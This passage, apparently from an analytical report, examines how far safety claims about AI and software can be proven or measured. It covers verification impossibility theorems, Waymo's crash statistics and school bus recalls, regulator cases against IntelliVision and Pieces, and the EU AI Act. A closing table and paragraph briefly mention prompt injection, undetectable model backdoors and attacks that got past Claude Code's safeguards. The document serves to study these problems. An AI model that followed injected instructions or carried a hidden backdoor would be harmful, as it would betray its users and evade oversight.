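Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection about complexity by pointing out that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them more likely to be true. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can understand the world well enough to carry out dangerous plans reliably, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This argument is weaker, because a dangerous plan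 can succeed by exploiting one weakness, while a safety proof has to account for all of them.

### Rice's theorem

Some also argue that proofs of safety are impossible in principle, usually starting from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any question about what programs do, as opposed to how they are written, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. It shows that no single method can answer such a question correctly for every program. One example is "Does this program ever start the press while someone is inside the line?"

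No checker can read every program and always answer correctly whether it is "safe" or "unsafe". For any checker that always gives one of these answers, a programmer can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and starts the press only if the answer is "safe". If the checker answers "safe", it is wrong because the program then starts the press and is unsafe. If it answers "unsafe", it is wrong because the program never starts the press and is safe.

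*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example in which nobody is trying to trick the checker. A program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. The program never opens the safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved. In one of Pérez-Acle's tests, the program checked every even number up to about two million without opening the safe, but this proves nothing about larger numbers.

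### Extensions to AI safety

Several recent papers apply results of this kind to AI. Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that must decide from the code alone whether an AI assistant's program may run. Watching a program for long enough will reveal any forbidden action it performs, but no method that relies on checkable evidence can clear every program that never performs one. If the rule is instead that a program must eventually answer every request, no such method can identify all the programs that comply or all those that do not.

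With a time limit, the gatekeeper can always answer the question by running the program until the limit. But for every checker that is never wrong, there is some program that takes about as long to check as to run to the limit.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that an accurate and trusted system must leave undecided some cases that people can prove. Here, "accurate" means that the system never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer, and "trusted" means that people assume it is accurate.

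Their example is a program, Q, that receives another program, P, and a record of the system's analysis of P. If the record is genuine and shows that the system concluded P always stops, Q runs P on the same input and then gives a different output from P's. Otherwise, Q stops immediately. If the system is accurate, Q always stops, because it only runs programs that stop. But the system can never conclude this. If it did, someone could give Q its own code and the record of that analysis, and Q's output would have to differ from itself, which is impossible. People who trust the system can use this reasoning to conclude that Q always stops. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to programs that might enter a harmful state, and describe it as a worst-case limit that leaves a vast number of cases solvable.

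In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every system that rewrites its own code, whether a safety property will survive the rewriting. He argues that using a second general AI system as a supervisor does not help, because the supervisor would need verifying too. He concludes that developers can automatically certify continuing safety only for a system that has stopped changing its behaviour.

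That conclusion is a stronger claim than it may look, because even if no algorithm can answer a question for every system, the answer for a particular system may still be provable. A developer could build a system that installs a change only if it comes with a proof that it preserves the safety property. Such a system would have to reject some harmless improvements, and Gumbau Mezquita counts such measures as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. He also accepts that it is possible to verify one fixed, finite system at one moment.

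In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) measures the complexity of a record of an AI system's behaviour by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. He proves that beyond some level of complexity, a fixed formal system cannot prove that a record both complies with a policy and is that complex. He concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all the complex records that comply.

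The conclusion does not follow from the theorem, which concerns the two statements together. If the policy is that a car's speed must stay below 30 kilometres per hour, for example, a verifier can read the speed from any record, however complicated, and certify that the record complies without also proving that it is complicated.

Panigrahy and Sharan's paper appeared in conference proceedings, and they thank anonymous reviewers in it. The papers by Pérez-Acle, Gumbau Mezquita and Hasan are preprints with no reported peer review, so their new results deserve more caution than the long-established Rice's theorem.

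### What the theorems leave possible

None of these theorems prevents a proof about a particular program. They rule out any single method that gives the right answer in every case, so a verifier must sometimes be wrong, fail to finish or stop without an answer. Stopping without an answer is usually acceptable for safety. Pérez-Acle gives the example of the eBPF verifier in the Linux operating system, which accepts an extension program only if it can prove that the program is safe. It also rejects some safe programs, which developers then have to rewrite in a form it can check.

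The difficult cases also seem to be rare unless someone constructs them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, running each one for only eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. Running each one for 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. These rates do not carry over to code that an AI assistant writes, because real programs are not random, and an attacker would deliberately write the difficult cases.

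Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying the camera's network, because the network does a fixed number of calculations on each frame and then stops. The number of possible frames is also finite, so a verifier could in principle try them all, but there are far too many. Even a picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey has about 10 to the power of 1,888 possible versions, which is why verifiers work with ranges.

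## Driverless cars: safety stated as a measured rate

A proof that a driverless car will never hurt anyone would need a world model of a whole city, including its cyclists, drunk drivers and burst water mains. Developers usually measure safety instead, by dividing the number of crashes by the miles their cars have driven and comparing the result with the rate for human drivers. This works well for common harms such as minor injuries, but badly for rare ones such as deaths.

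### 275 million miles without a death

In 2013, 32,719 people died in crashes on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that its death rate was no higher.

Their calculation is the rule of three with miles in place of tests, using 2.996 as a more exact value for the 3. The human death rate is 0.0000000109 per mile, so at 95% confidence the number of miles the fleet must drive without a death is

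2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. If one person died during the driving, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

Injuries are much easier to measure. Americans reported 77 injuries for every 100 million miles driven, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough evidence that driverless cars' injury rate is no higher.

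The 275 million miles would only show that the death rate is probably no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. By their method, a fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would have to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing that it was better. Safer cars have fewer failures to count. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "simply drive their way to safety" and need other methods as well.

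The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli had reached a similar conclusion about software in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they argue that statistical testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. If a flight computer may fail at most once in a billion hours, then by the rule of three its makers need 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take a thousand copies running day and night about 340 years.

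Butler and Finelli also considered two ways round the problem. Reliability growth models use a program's past failures and repairs to predict its future failure rate, but they still need far too much testing. The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, in the hope that they will not all fail together. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But Butler and Finelli point out that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low rates, because they would take too long.

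### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes the largest comparison of this kind. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts every crash in which one of its cars was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault, and records the worst injury to anyone involved.

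The next table shows counts derived from Waymo's published percentages. Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals from the number of crashes, using an exact method for rare events. The intervals in the table use the same kind of calculation, but with the human rate treated as known exactly.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
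| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain any of these differences. Even the widest interval, based on only three crashes, includes only reductions of 85% or more. There were also fewer crashes that injured pedestrians (7, compared with an expected 93) and cyclists (9, compared with an expected 65).

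The reduction varies widely by crash type. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. Airbags opened in nine head-on crashes, against an expected 13, a difference that is not statistically significant.

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, with a 5% chance of causing none. Even a record of no deaths would therefore narrowly miss the usual 95% standard. With one death, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. These figures are rough, since the national rate includes freeways and Waymo's comparison does not.

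Waymo also has indirect evidence about deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. The results are encouraging, but they assume that the simulated drivers and cars behave like real ones.

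### How Waymo built the human benchmark

Companies that run driverless cars must report even minor collisions to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator. Human drivers often don't call the police after a crash, so comparing the two sets of reports directly would be unfair to Waymo. To calculate a human injury rate, Waymo's researchers used police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. They counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They then gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, and raised the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported.

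Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The result also depends on whether researchers count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo is right to use the higher figure, because when two human drivers collide, the national mileage includes both their cars, whereas Waymo's mileage includes only its own cars.

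The percentage reductions also depend on the human crash rate in each city. Waymo's cars had 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.67 in San Francisco. But this was 71% below the human rate in Phoenix and 90% below it in San Francisco, where the human rate was more than three times as high.

The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be less favorable to Waymo, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. The benchmark also includes older cars with fewer safety features, although this seems to matter little. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

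Independent criticism has mostly been about coverage. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Some safety advocates call the data incomplete, according to *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026). Waymo's own method leaves one gap, because the company counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms the injury, and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Only three serious crashes are on record, so two more would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%, which would still be large.

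Waymo's employees did most of this analysis, but they published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The evidence for fewer injuries on these cities' surface streets is strong, but it doesn't cover freeways. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 after several entered active construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that the company then stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States.

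### Passing stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children and wait until it has finished. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for school buses.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company's software had long included a feature to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved out of its way. The old feature caused this only in combination with the new predictions.

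The first known school bus safety violation was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company formally recalled the software in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools recorded six more. In one of the Austin cases, the car drove on while a student was crossing the street.

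None of this would have changed Waymo's crash rates, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone is not counted. If one of these cars had seriously injured a child, the number of serious crashes would have risen from three to four, and the reduction would have fallen from 95% to 93%. As with the error rates for police face matching, a good average can hide a much worse result in one part of the data. The fault was also in every Waymo car with the August release, whereas a human who ignores a bus's stop sign is only one driver.

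The violations continued after the correction. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas* (January 2026) reported at least four since the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes a case from 12 January in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

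The November update dealt with a faulty calculation, but this time a person gave the wrong information. The remote assistants are part of Waymo's system, so a safety claim for the cars also depends on the assistants answering correctly.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying that "a majority of incidents" came after the repair. The violation rate may still have fallen, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period since the repair was almost a year, with many more miles driven. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

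Waymo also told CBS News that it was confident its cars did better around school buses than human drivers, who had committed over 10,000 violations a year in Austin. Comparing total violations cannot settle this, because there are far more human drivers. The comparison should use violations per school bus encountered, which Waymo could measure quickly because it says its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week. If they encountered 3,000 in a week and passed none illegally, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 1 in 1,000.

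Besides the school bus failures, Waymo recalled its software in 2026 because cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. The company first restricted where and in what weather the cars could operate (NHTSA, 2026). Two further recalls concerned closed freeway lanes and intersections where a police officer was directing traffic.

### What an update does to past evidence

Waymo's 271 million miles combine many software releases, so no single release accounts for all of them. The company says, correctly, that dividing the miles by release would leave too few for firm conclusions.

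Waymo was driving roughly 4 million miles a week in spring 2026. The next table shows how long a new release would have to drive at that pace, without causing any cases of a given harm, before the upper bound on its rate of that harm fell to the human rate.

| Harm | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury crash | 3.77 | 0.8 million | A day and a half |
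| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | Three and a half weeks |
| Death (2013 national rate) | 0.0109 | 275 million | 16 months |

A new release would probably cause some injuries in its first days, but a week would still be enough to show that its injury rate is below the human rate. With three injury crashes in 4 million miles, the upper bound would be about half the human rate. To show the same for deaths, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for 16 months, but the faulty release of August 2025 and its correction were dated 11 weeks apart.

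Evidence from earlier releases is still useful after an update, because most of the software usually stays the same and a good record over many releases is evidence that Waymo's way of making and checking updates works. But that is evidence about Waymo's engineers, and it supports the next release only if they are as careful as before and the change is no riskier than earlier ones. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, makes the same point about aircraft. Regulators can see that most large airliners have had few accidents, but when they certify a new type they have to decide whether it will be an exception.

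Waymo says it checks every new release against a set of criteria before using it on the road, but the school bus fault still passed these checks in August 2025.

A regulator can make the opposite mistake and assume that a fault introduced by a new release was also in older ones. When NHTSA opened its first school bus investigation in October 2025, it noted that Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before. If Waymo is right that the behaviour began with the August release, the cars drove most of those miles without the fault.

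### "Absence of unreasonable risk"

Waymo relies on a safety case to show that its cars are safe enough, and does not claim that its crash rates show this. Before each release, the safety case has to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". The company lists the hazards, sets a criterion for each, and checks whether the evidence meets it.

ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, defines a risk as unreasonable if society's moral standards would make it unacceptable in the circumstances. Guide 51 similarly defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the ISO 26262 approach to AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, but does not set a maximum crash rate.

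A judgement of this kind is unavoidable because no useful car is free of risk. A fixed limit on deaths per mile would not replace that judgement, because nobody could check a new release against the limit in time. Waymo also cites a RAND study that found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones.

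The developer usually decides how much risk is unreasonable. It chooses the hazards, the criteria and the evidence, even though it loses money if it keeps its cars off the road. An independent assessor can check whether the evidence meets the criteria, but may have no firm basis for rejecting the criteria.

In the school bus case, Austin's school district asked Waymo in November 2025 to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directed defect investigations at NHTSA, wrote to ask whether the company had done so. According to a district spokesperson quoted by CBS News, Waymo refused the district's request. Both sides knew about the violations and knew that nobody had been hurt, but the district thought the remaining risk to children was too high for Waymo to keep driving at those times, and Waymo disagreed. Neither a crash rate nor the RAND argument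 about total harm could settle that disagreement.

One way to judge what is reasonable is to compare the cars with human drivers, and Waymo's safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall. But human drivers can be a low standard. When the Waymo car broke Texas law by passing a school bus on 12 January, it behaved no worse than the traffic around it, because five other vehicles passed the same bus.

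## Claims that regulators challenged, and what the law asks for

In 2024, American regulators challenged two companies over safety and accuracy claims much simpler than Waymo's. IntelliVision claimed that its face recognition software had no bias, and Pieces Technologies claimed that its hospital software almost never made a serious mistake.

### "Zero gender or racial bias"

IntelliVision, a California company, sold face recognition software to other manufacturers. Its parent company used the software in a home security system and a touch panel, which residents could unlock by scanning their faces. In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American law against misleading advertising, announced a case against IntelliVision. The FTC's *Complaint* quotes the company's website, which advertised "zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces".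 The website carried claims of this kind from late 2018 to early 2024.

| IntelliVision's claim | The FTC's allegation | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | Its algorithms were outside the top 100 in a government test | False or misleading |
| Trained on millions of faces | It used images of about 100,000 people and made variants of them | False or misleading |
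| Zero gender or racial bias | Error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and the company had no tests to support the claim | False, misleading or unsubstantiated |
| A photo or video cannot fool the system | Its tests were insufficient and did not compare groups | False, misleading or unsubstantiated |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American measurement institute, ran the government test and publishes its results. IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The ranking in the complaint dates from December 2023 and concerns one kind of error, failing to match two pictures of the same person.

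A developer would need twenty versions of each person's face to turn 100,000 people into two million faces. New angles and lighting can help a network recognise someone it has already seen, but they add no new people. Even two million different people would not have supported the claim about bias, because a large training set is only a reason to hope for equal error rates. Only a test can show how close the software comes to them.

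The FTC charged that IntelliVision's claim about bias was unsubstantiated. An advertiser needs evidence for a claim when it makes the claim, so the FTC needed to show only that IntelliVision had no tests supporting it, not that the software was biased.

All five FTC commissioners voted for the case, but Andrew Ferguson did not want the vote to settle what "bias" means. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) points out that unequal error rates are only one possible definition, and that others might depend on the developers' intentions or on how hard they tried to avoid artificial disparities. IntelliVision had not said which definition it meant, so in his view it had to substantiate every reasonable reading of its claim. One such reading is that error rates are equal for every group, a standard the police software tested in Britain did not meet at its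 usual settings.

### The order and whether it still stands

IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has tested them. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, the company must not misrepresent its software's accuracy, its performance across groups or its ability to detect a photo held up to the camera. It may make claims about accuracy or lack of bias only if it already has "competent and reliable testing" to support them. Qualified people must carry out the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept.

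The order sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of people for a test, but IntelliVision must document how many images and how many different people a test includes. A similar record for the training data would have immediately exposed the "millions of faces" claim. For five years after it last makes a claim, the company must also keep any evidence that contradicts it. According to the FTC, each violation of a final order can bring a civil penalty of up to $51,744.

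Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025), a law firm's summary, dates the final order to 8 January 2025. The order lasts 20 years, but in July 2025 the White House told the FTC to review all its orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate customer reviews.

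The FTC's reasons for setting aside the Rytr order do not apply to IntelliVision. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the agency objected that it had penalised Rytr for a tool that customers might misuse. It also promised to keep acting against companies that deceive people about what their AI can do, which is what it accused IntelliVision of. Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, opposed the Rytr order from the start and supported the one against IntelliVision. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same distinction in the agency's recent cases. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service.

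The entry *FTC investigation into IntelliVision regarding alleged bias* in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation still listed the order as in force in June 2026. There has been no report of the FTC cancelling it since.

### A "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that uses a language model to summarise patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. Such models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state things with no basis in the records. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. These two limits are equal, so a buyer would need to know how "critical" differs from "severe".

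In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. In his press release, he accused the company of "deceptive claims" that put the public interest at risk. But as Healthcare Dive reported, the release described the figures only as "likely inaccurate", so they may have been right. Paxton's office did not answer Healthcare Dive's questions about how it had investigated.

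Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. It said that the press release misrepresented the settlement and that the settlement did not mention the safety of its products. It also pointed out that the industry has no common standard for classifying hallucinations in clinical summaries.

The settlement carries no financial penalty. If Pieces uses such figures in its marketing, it must disclose how it defines and calculates them. It must also tell current and future customers about any known uses of its products that could do harm, and accept monitoring. These terms last five years, although Pieces could ask to end them after one. The settlement also binds successors, and Dallas Innovates' *Pieces Technologies* records that another Dallas company, Smarter Technologies, had bought Pieces by September 2025.

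Texas therefore required less than the FTC did. Pieces has to explain its figure to customers, while IntelliVision must have adequate tests before it publishes one. The explanation is still useful to a hospital that knows what to look for in it.

### What the figure would need

By the rule of three, a bound of 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence requires

3 / 0.00001 = 300,000

independent summaries, all checked, without one severe error. If the checkers found a single severe error, the number would rise to about 474,000. Pieces had certainly produced enough summaries. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* gives the company's total as more than 5.4 million, among which a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 54 severe errors. But only the summaries that somebody has checked count as tests. At five minutes each, a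 physician working 2,000 hours a year would need twelve and a half years to read 300,000.

Pieces has a cheaper method, which a spokesperson described to Healthcare Dive. The company selects summaries at random, and a second AI system compares them with the medical records and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician reviews only the flagged summaries. Random selection is a good start, but the physician never sees a severe error that the second system misses, and the summary passes as correct.

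Suppose the second system flags a share d of all severe errors. If the physician confirms none in n summaries, the upper bound on the true rate is about 3/(n × d). A system that flags half of the severe errors would have to screen 600,000 summaries to support the advertised figure, and one that flags a tenth would have to screen 3 million.

The company therefore has to measure d. Physicians could read a sample of the unflagged summaries, but they would have to read 300,000 to show directly that fewer than 1 in 100,000 contain a severe error, and the second system would have saved no work. The company could instead plant errors, which takes less work. If the second system flags all of 300 planted errors, it probably misses at most 1% of errors like them. Real errors may be harder to spot, particularly if the two systems derive from the same upstream model and misread the same abbreviation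 in a patient's notes.

The company also has to decide what "severe" means before anyone looks at the results. If a summary wrongly records "no known allergies" for a patient who is allergic to penicillin, a reviewer who knows that nobody gave the patient penicillin may be tempted to call the error moderate. Suppose reviewers find six borderline errors of this kind in 300,000 summaries, and no others. If they count none as severe, the upper bound on the rate of severe errors is 1 in 100,000. If they count all six, it is about 1 in 25,000. The company could advertise either figure for the same software.

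None of this shows that the advertised rate was wrong. A hospital would need the number of summaries checked, the value of d and the written definition before relying on the figure.

### Residual risk and accuracy in the EU AI Act

IntelliVision's advertising had run for about five years before the FTC acted. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties that developers must meet before they sell a system. Most of these duties apply only to high-risk uses, which include identifying people by their faces and selecting job applicants. The Act's high-risk biometric category excludes software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, for instance to unlock a device.

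These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already had European safety rules, such as lifts.

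Article 9, like Guide 51, allows some risk to remain. Developers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, and what remains must be risk that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The article does not specify who makes that judgement. In practice it is usually the developer, who runs the risk management system and, for most uses on the list, also carries out the formal check of whether the product complies. Waymo similarly decides which risks are unreasonable.

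The same article requires developers to test against measures and thresholds they defined beforehand. If the Act classed its product as high-risk, a company in Pieces' position would have to define "severe" before counting errors.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the developer must declare in the instructions for use, along with the metrics used to measure it. The article sets no general minimum and does not require the developer to state the number of tests or a statistical upper bound on the error rate. "Fewer than 1 severe hallucination in 100,000 summaries" would satisfy this wording whether the developer had checked 300,000 summaries or 300. The developer must include the test reports in the technical documentation, but that is for the authorities, and a buyer may never see it. Under Article 13, the instructions should also give performance for particular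 groups of people "when appropriate". A supplier of police software who declared only an average would have to argue that a breakdown by group was not appropriate.

### Free of errors "to the best extent possible"

Article 10 covers the data for training and testing. Its wording on errors changed as the law passed through the EU's institutions.

| Text | Requirement on errors in the data |
|---|---|
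| Commission's proposal, 2021 | "free of errors" |
| Council's position, 2022 | "to the best extent possible, free of errors" |
| Parliament's position, 2023 | "appropriately vetted for errors" |
| Final Act, 2024 | "to the best extent possible, free of errors" |

The 2021 proposal also required data to be "representative" and "complete". The final Act requires them to be "sufficiently representative", and complete only to the best extent possible, in view of the system's purpose. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, said in 2022 that it had changed the requirements, including those on data quality, to make them more technically feasible and less burdensome. The Commission may never have meant its wording literally, since in an introductory paragraph of the same proposal it asked for data that were "sufficiently" free of errors.

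Critics can object that the new wording gives developers an excuse. If the annotators for the factory camera never labelled crouching workers, the manufacturer could argue that its data were as good as its budget and deadline allowed. Article 10 does not settle whether cost may be considered, and the manufacturer knows far better than any regulator what it could have done.

The 2021 wording would have been worse, though. Even well-known test sets have wrong labels on at least 3.3% of their examples on average, so almost every developer with a large dataset would have broken the law on the day it took effect. Fines under the Act for breaches of this kind can reach €15 million or 3% of a large company's worldwide turnover. Regulators would have had to either ignore the rule or choose which of these developers to fine. A strict duty would also have discouraged developers from checking their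 labels, because any errors they recorded would have been evidence of a breach.

A duty nobody can meet is a poor one, but that reply does not fully answer the objection, because somebody still has to tell avoidable errors from unavoidable ones. The crouching workers are an easy case, because one more sentence in the annotators' instructions would have prevented the fault. Random errors in half a per cent of 10 million frames are a harder case. Checking every frame again for ten seconds would take about 28,000 hours, which is possible, but it is unclear whether the law expects it.

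A regulator can judge such cases only from records of how the developer looked for errors, what it found and why it stopped. Article 10 requires developers to identify gaps and shortcomings in their data, but it sets no sample size or acceptable error rate. The FTC's order against IntelliVision is stricter in one respect, because it requires the company to keep evidence that contradicts its claims. A similar rule for label checks would make it much harder for a developer to claim it had done its best when its own records showed otherwise.

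It also matters who must be able to avoid the error. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines software that uses another company's language model to rank job applicants. The company that builds this software must meet the high-risk requirements even if the model's supplier does not give it the technical information it needs. The company cannot correct errors in training data it has never seen. If "possible" in Article 10 means possible for that company, those errors may be nobody's responsibility under the article, but if it means possible for anyone, the company has to answer for data that only its supplier can check.

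## What the cases share and how to word a safety claim

The AI Act will require developers to declare how accurate their systems are, but leaves most of the wording to them. Developers who want to claim only what the evidence supports can learn from the assumptions in earlier cases that failed or that nobody could check.

| Case | Assumption | How the problem came to light | Can anyone measure its size? | What reduces it |
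|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police face matching | Error rates are similar for all groups | A laboratory reported rates by sex and ethnicity | Yes, for similar people and photographs | A better algorithm or a higher threshold |
| Test labels | The recorded answers are correct | Reviewers checked them again | Partly, since reviewers miss some errors | Labels from an independent source |
| Claude's servers | Customers get the configuration that was tested | Users complained | Yes, afterwards | Constant testing on the servers customers use |
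| Prompt injection | The model treats what it reads as data | Testers attacked it | Only for the attacks they tried | Limits on what the agent can do |
| Faulty chips | The chip calculates correctly | Researchers compared it with a healthy one | Partly, since many faults go unnoticed | Repeating work on another machine |
| LiteLLM | New versions come from the real developers | A mistake made the malware visible | Downloads yes, victims no | Fixed versions and a waiting period |
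| Hidden backdoors | The supplier trained the model as agreed | Mathematicians proved that inspection can fail | No | Reasons to trust how the supplier trained it |
| Verified networks | The computer calculates what the proof describes | Researchers built counterexamples | Not for ordinary networks | A fixed order and precision of arithmetic |
| Waymo and school buses | An update adds no new faults | Cars drove past stopped buses | Yes, per bus encountered | A recall, though violations continued |

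In most of these cases, the problem was revealed by a different kind of evidence than had supported the claim. Anthropic's evaluations showed nothing clearly wrong while its users were finding Thai characters in English answers. Anthropic would probably have kept missing the fault if it had only run more of the same evaluations.

The table is also a biased sample. It contains only problems that somebody noticed or looked for, so it can't show how common unnoticed ones are.

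### Random, systematic and deliberate faults

Engineers can measure the rate of a random fault, such as a relay wearing out, and put that rate in a safety claim. The rate will probably be similar next year if conditions do not change.

A systematic fault recurs whenever a certain condition does. Suppose a hospital's software overlooks every urgent patient whose notes are in Welsh. This fault adds 0.1 percentage points to the share of urgent patients overlooked at a hospital where one in 1,000 has Welsh notes, and 20 percentage points where one in five does. Because the miss rate depends on the hospital as well as the software, it is valid only for the stated operating conditions.

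Safety standards therefore set no target failure rates for software, as Kläs and colleagues explain. The standards instead require more rigorous development methods where a failure would be more dangerous. Khlaaf points out that many of these methods do not carry over to machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Kläs and colleagues argue that developers of machine learning models should estimate how often the remaining systematic faults will become active. That is reasonable if developers know how often the conditions that activate those faults occur, but they have no frequencies for conditions that nobody has thought of.

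A deliberate fault is even harder to quantify, because an attacker chooses the condition that triggers it. In a commissioned test of Claude Code, safeguards stopped all 720 attacks, but the same safeguards failed against most of one researcher's attempts. A developer can report how many attacks of a stated kind succeeded, but next year's success rate depends on who attacks and what they have learned by then.

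A fault can belong to more than one kind. For example, wear may damage a chip at random, and the chip then gives the same wrong product whenever it multiplies the same numbers.

### Adding the risks

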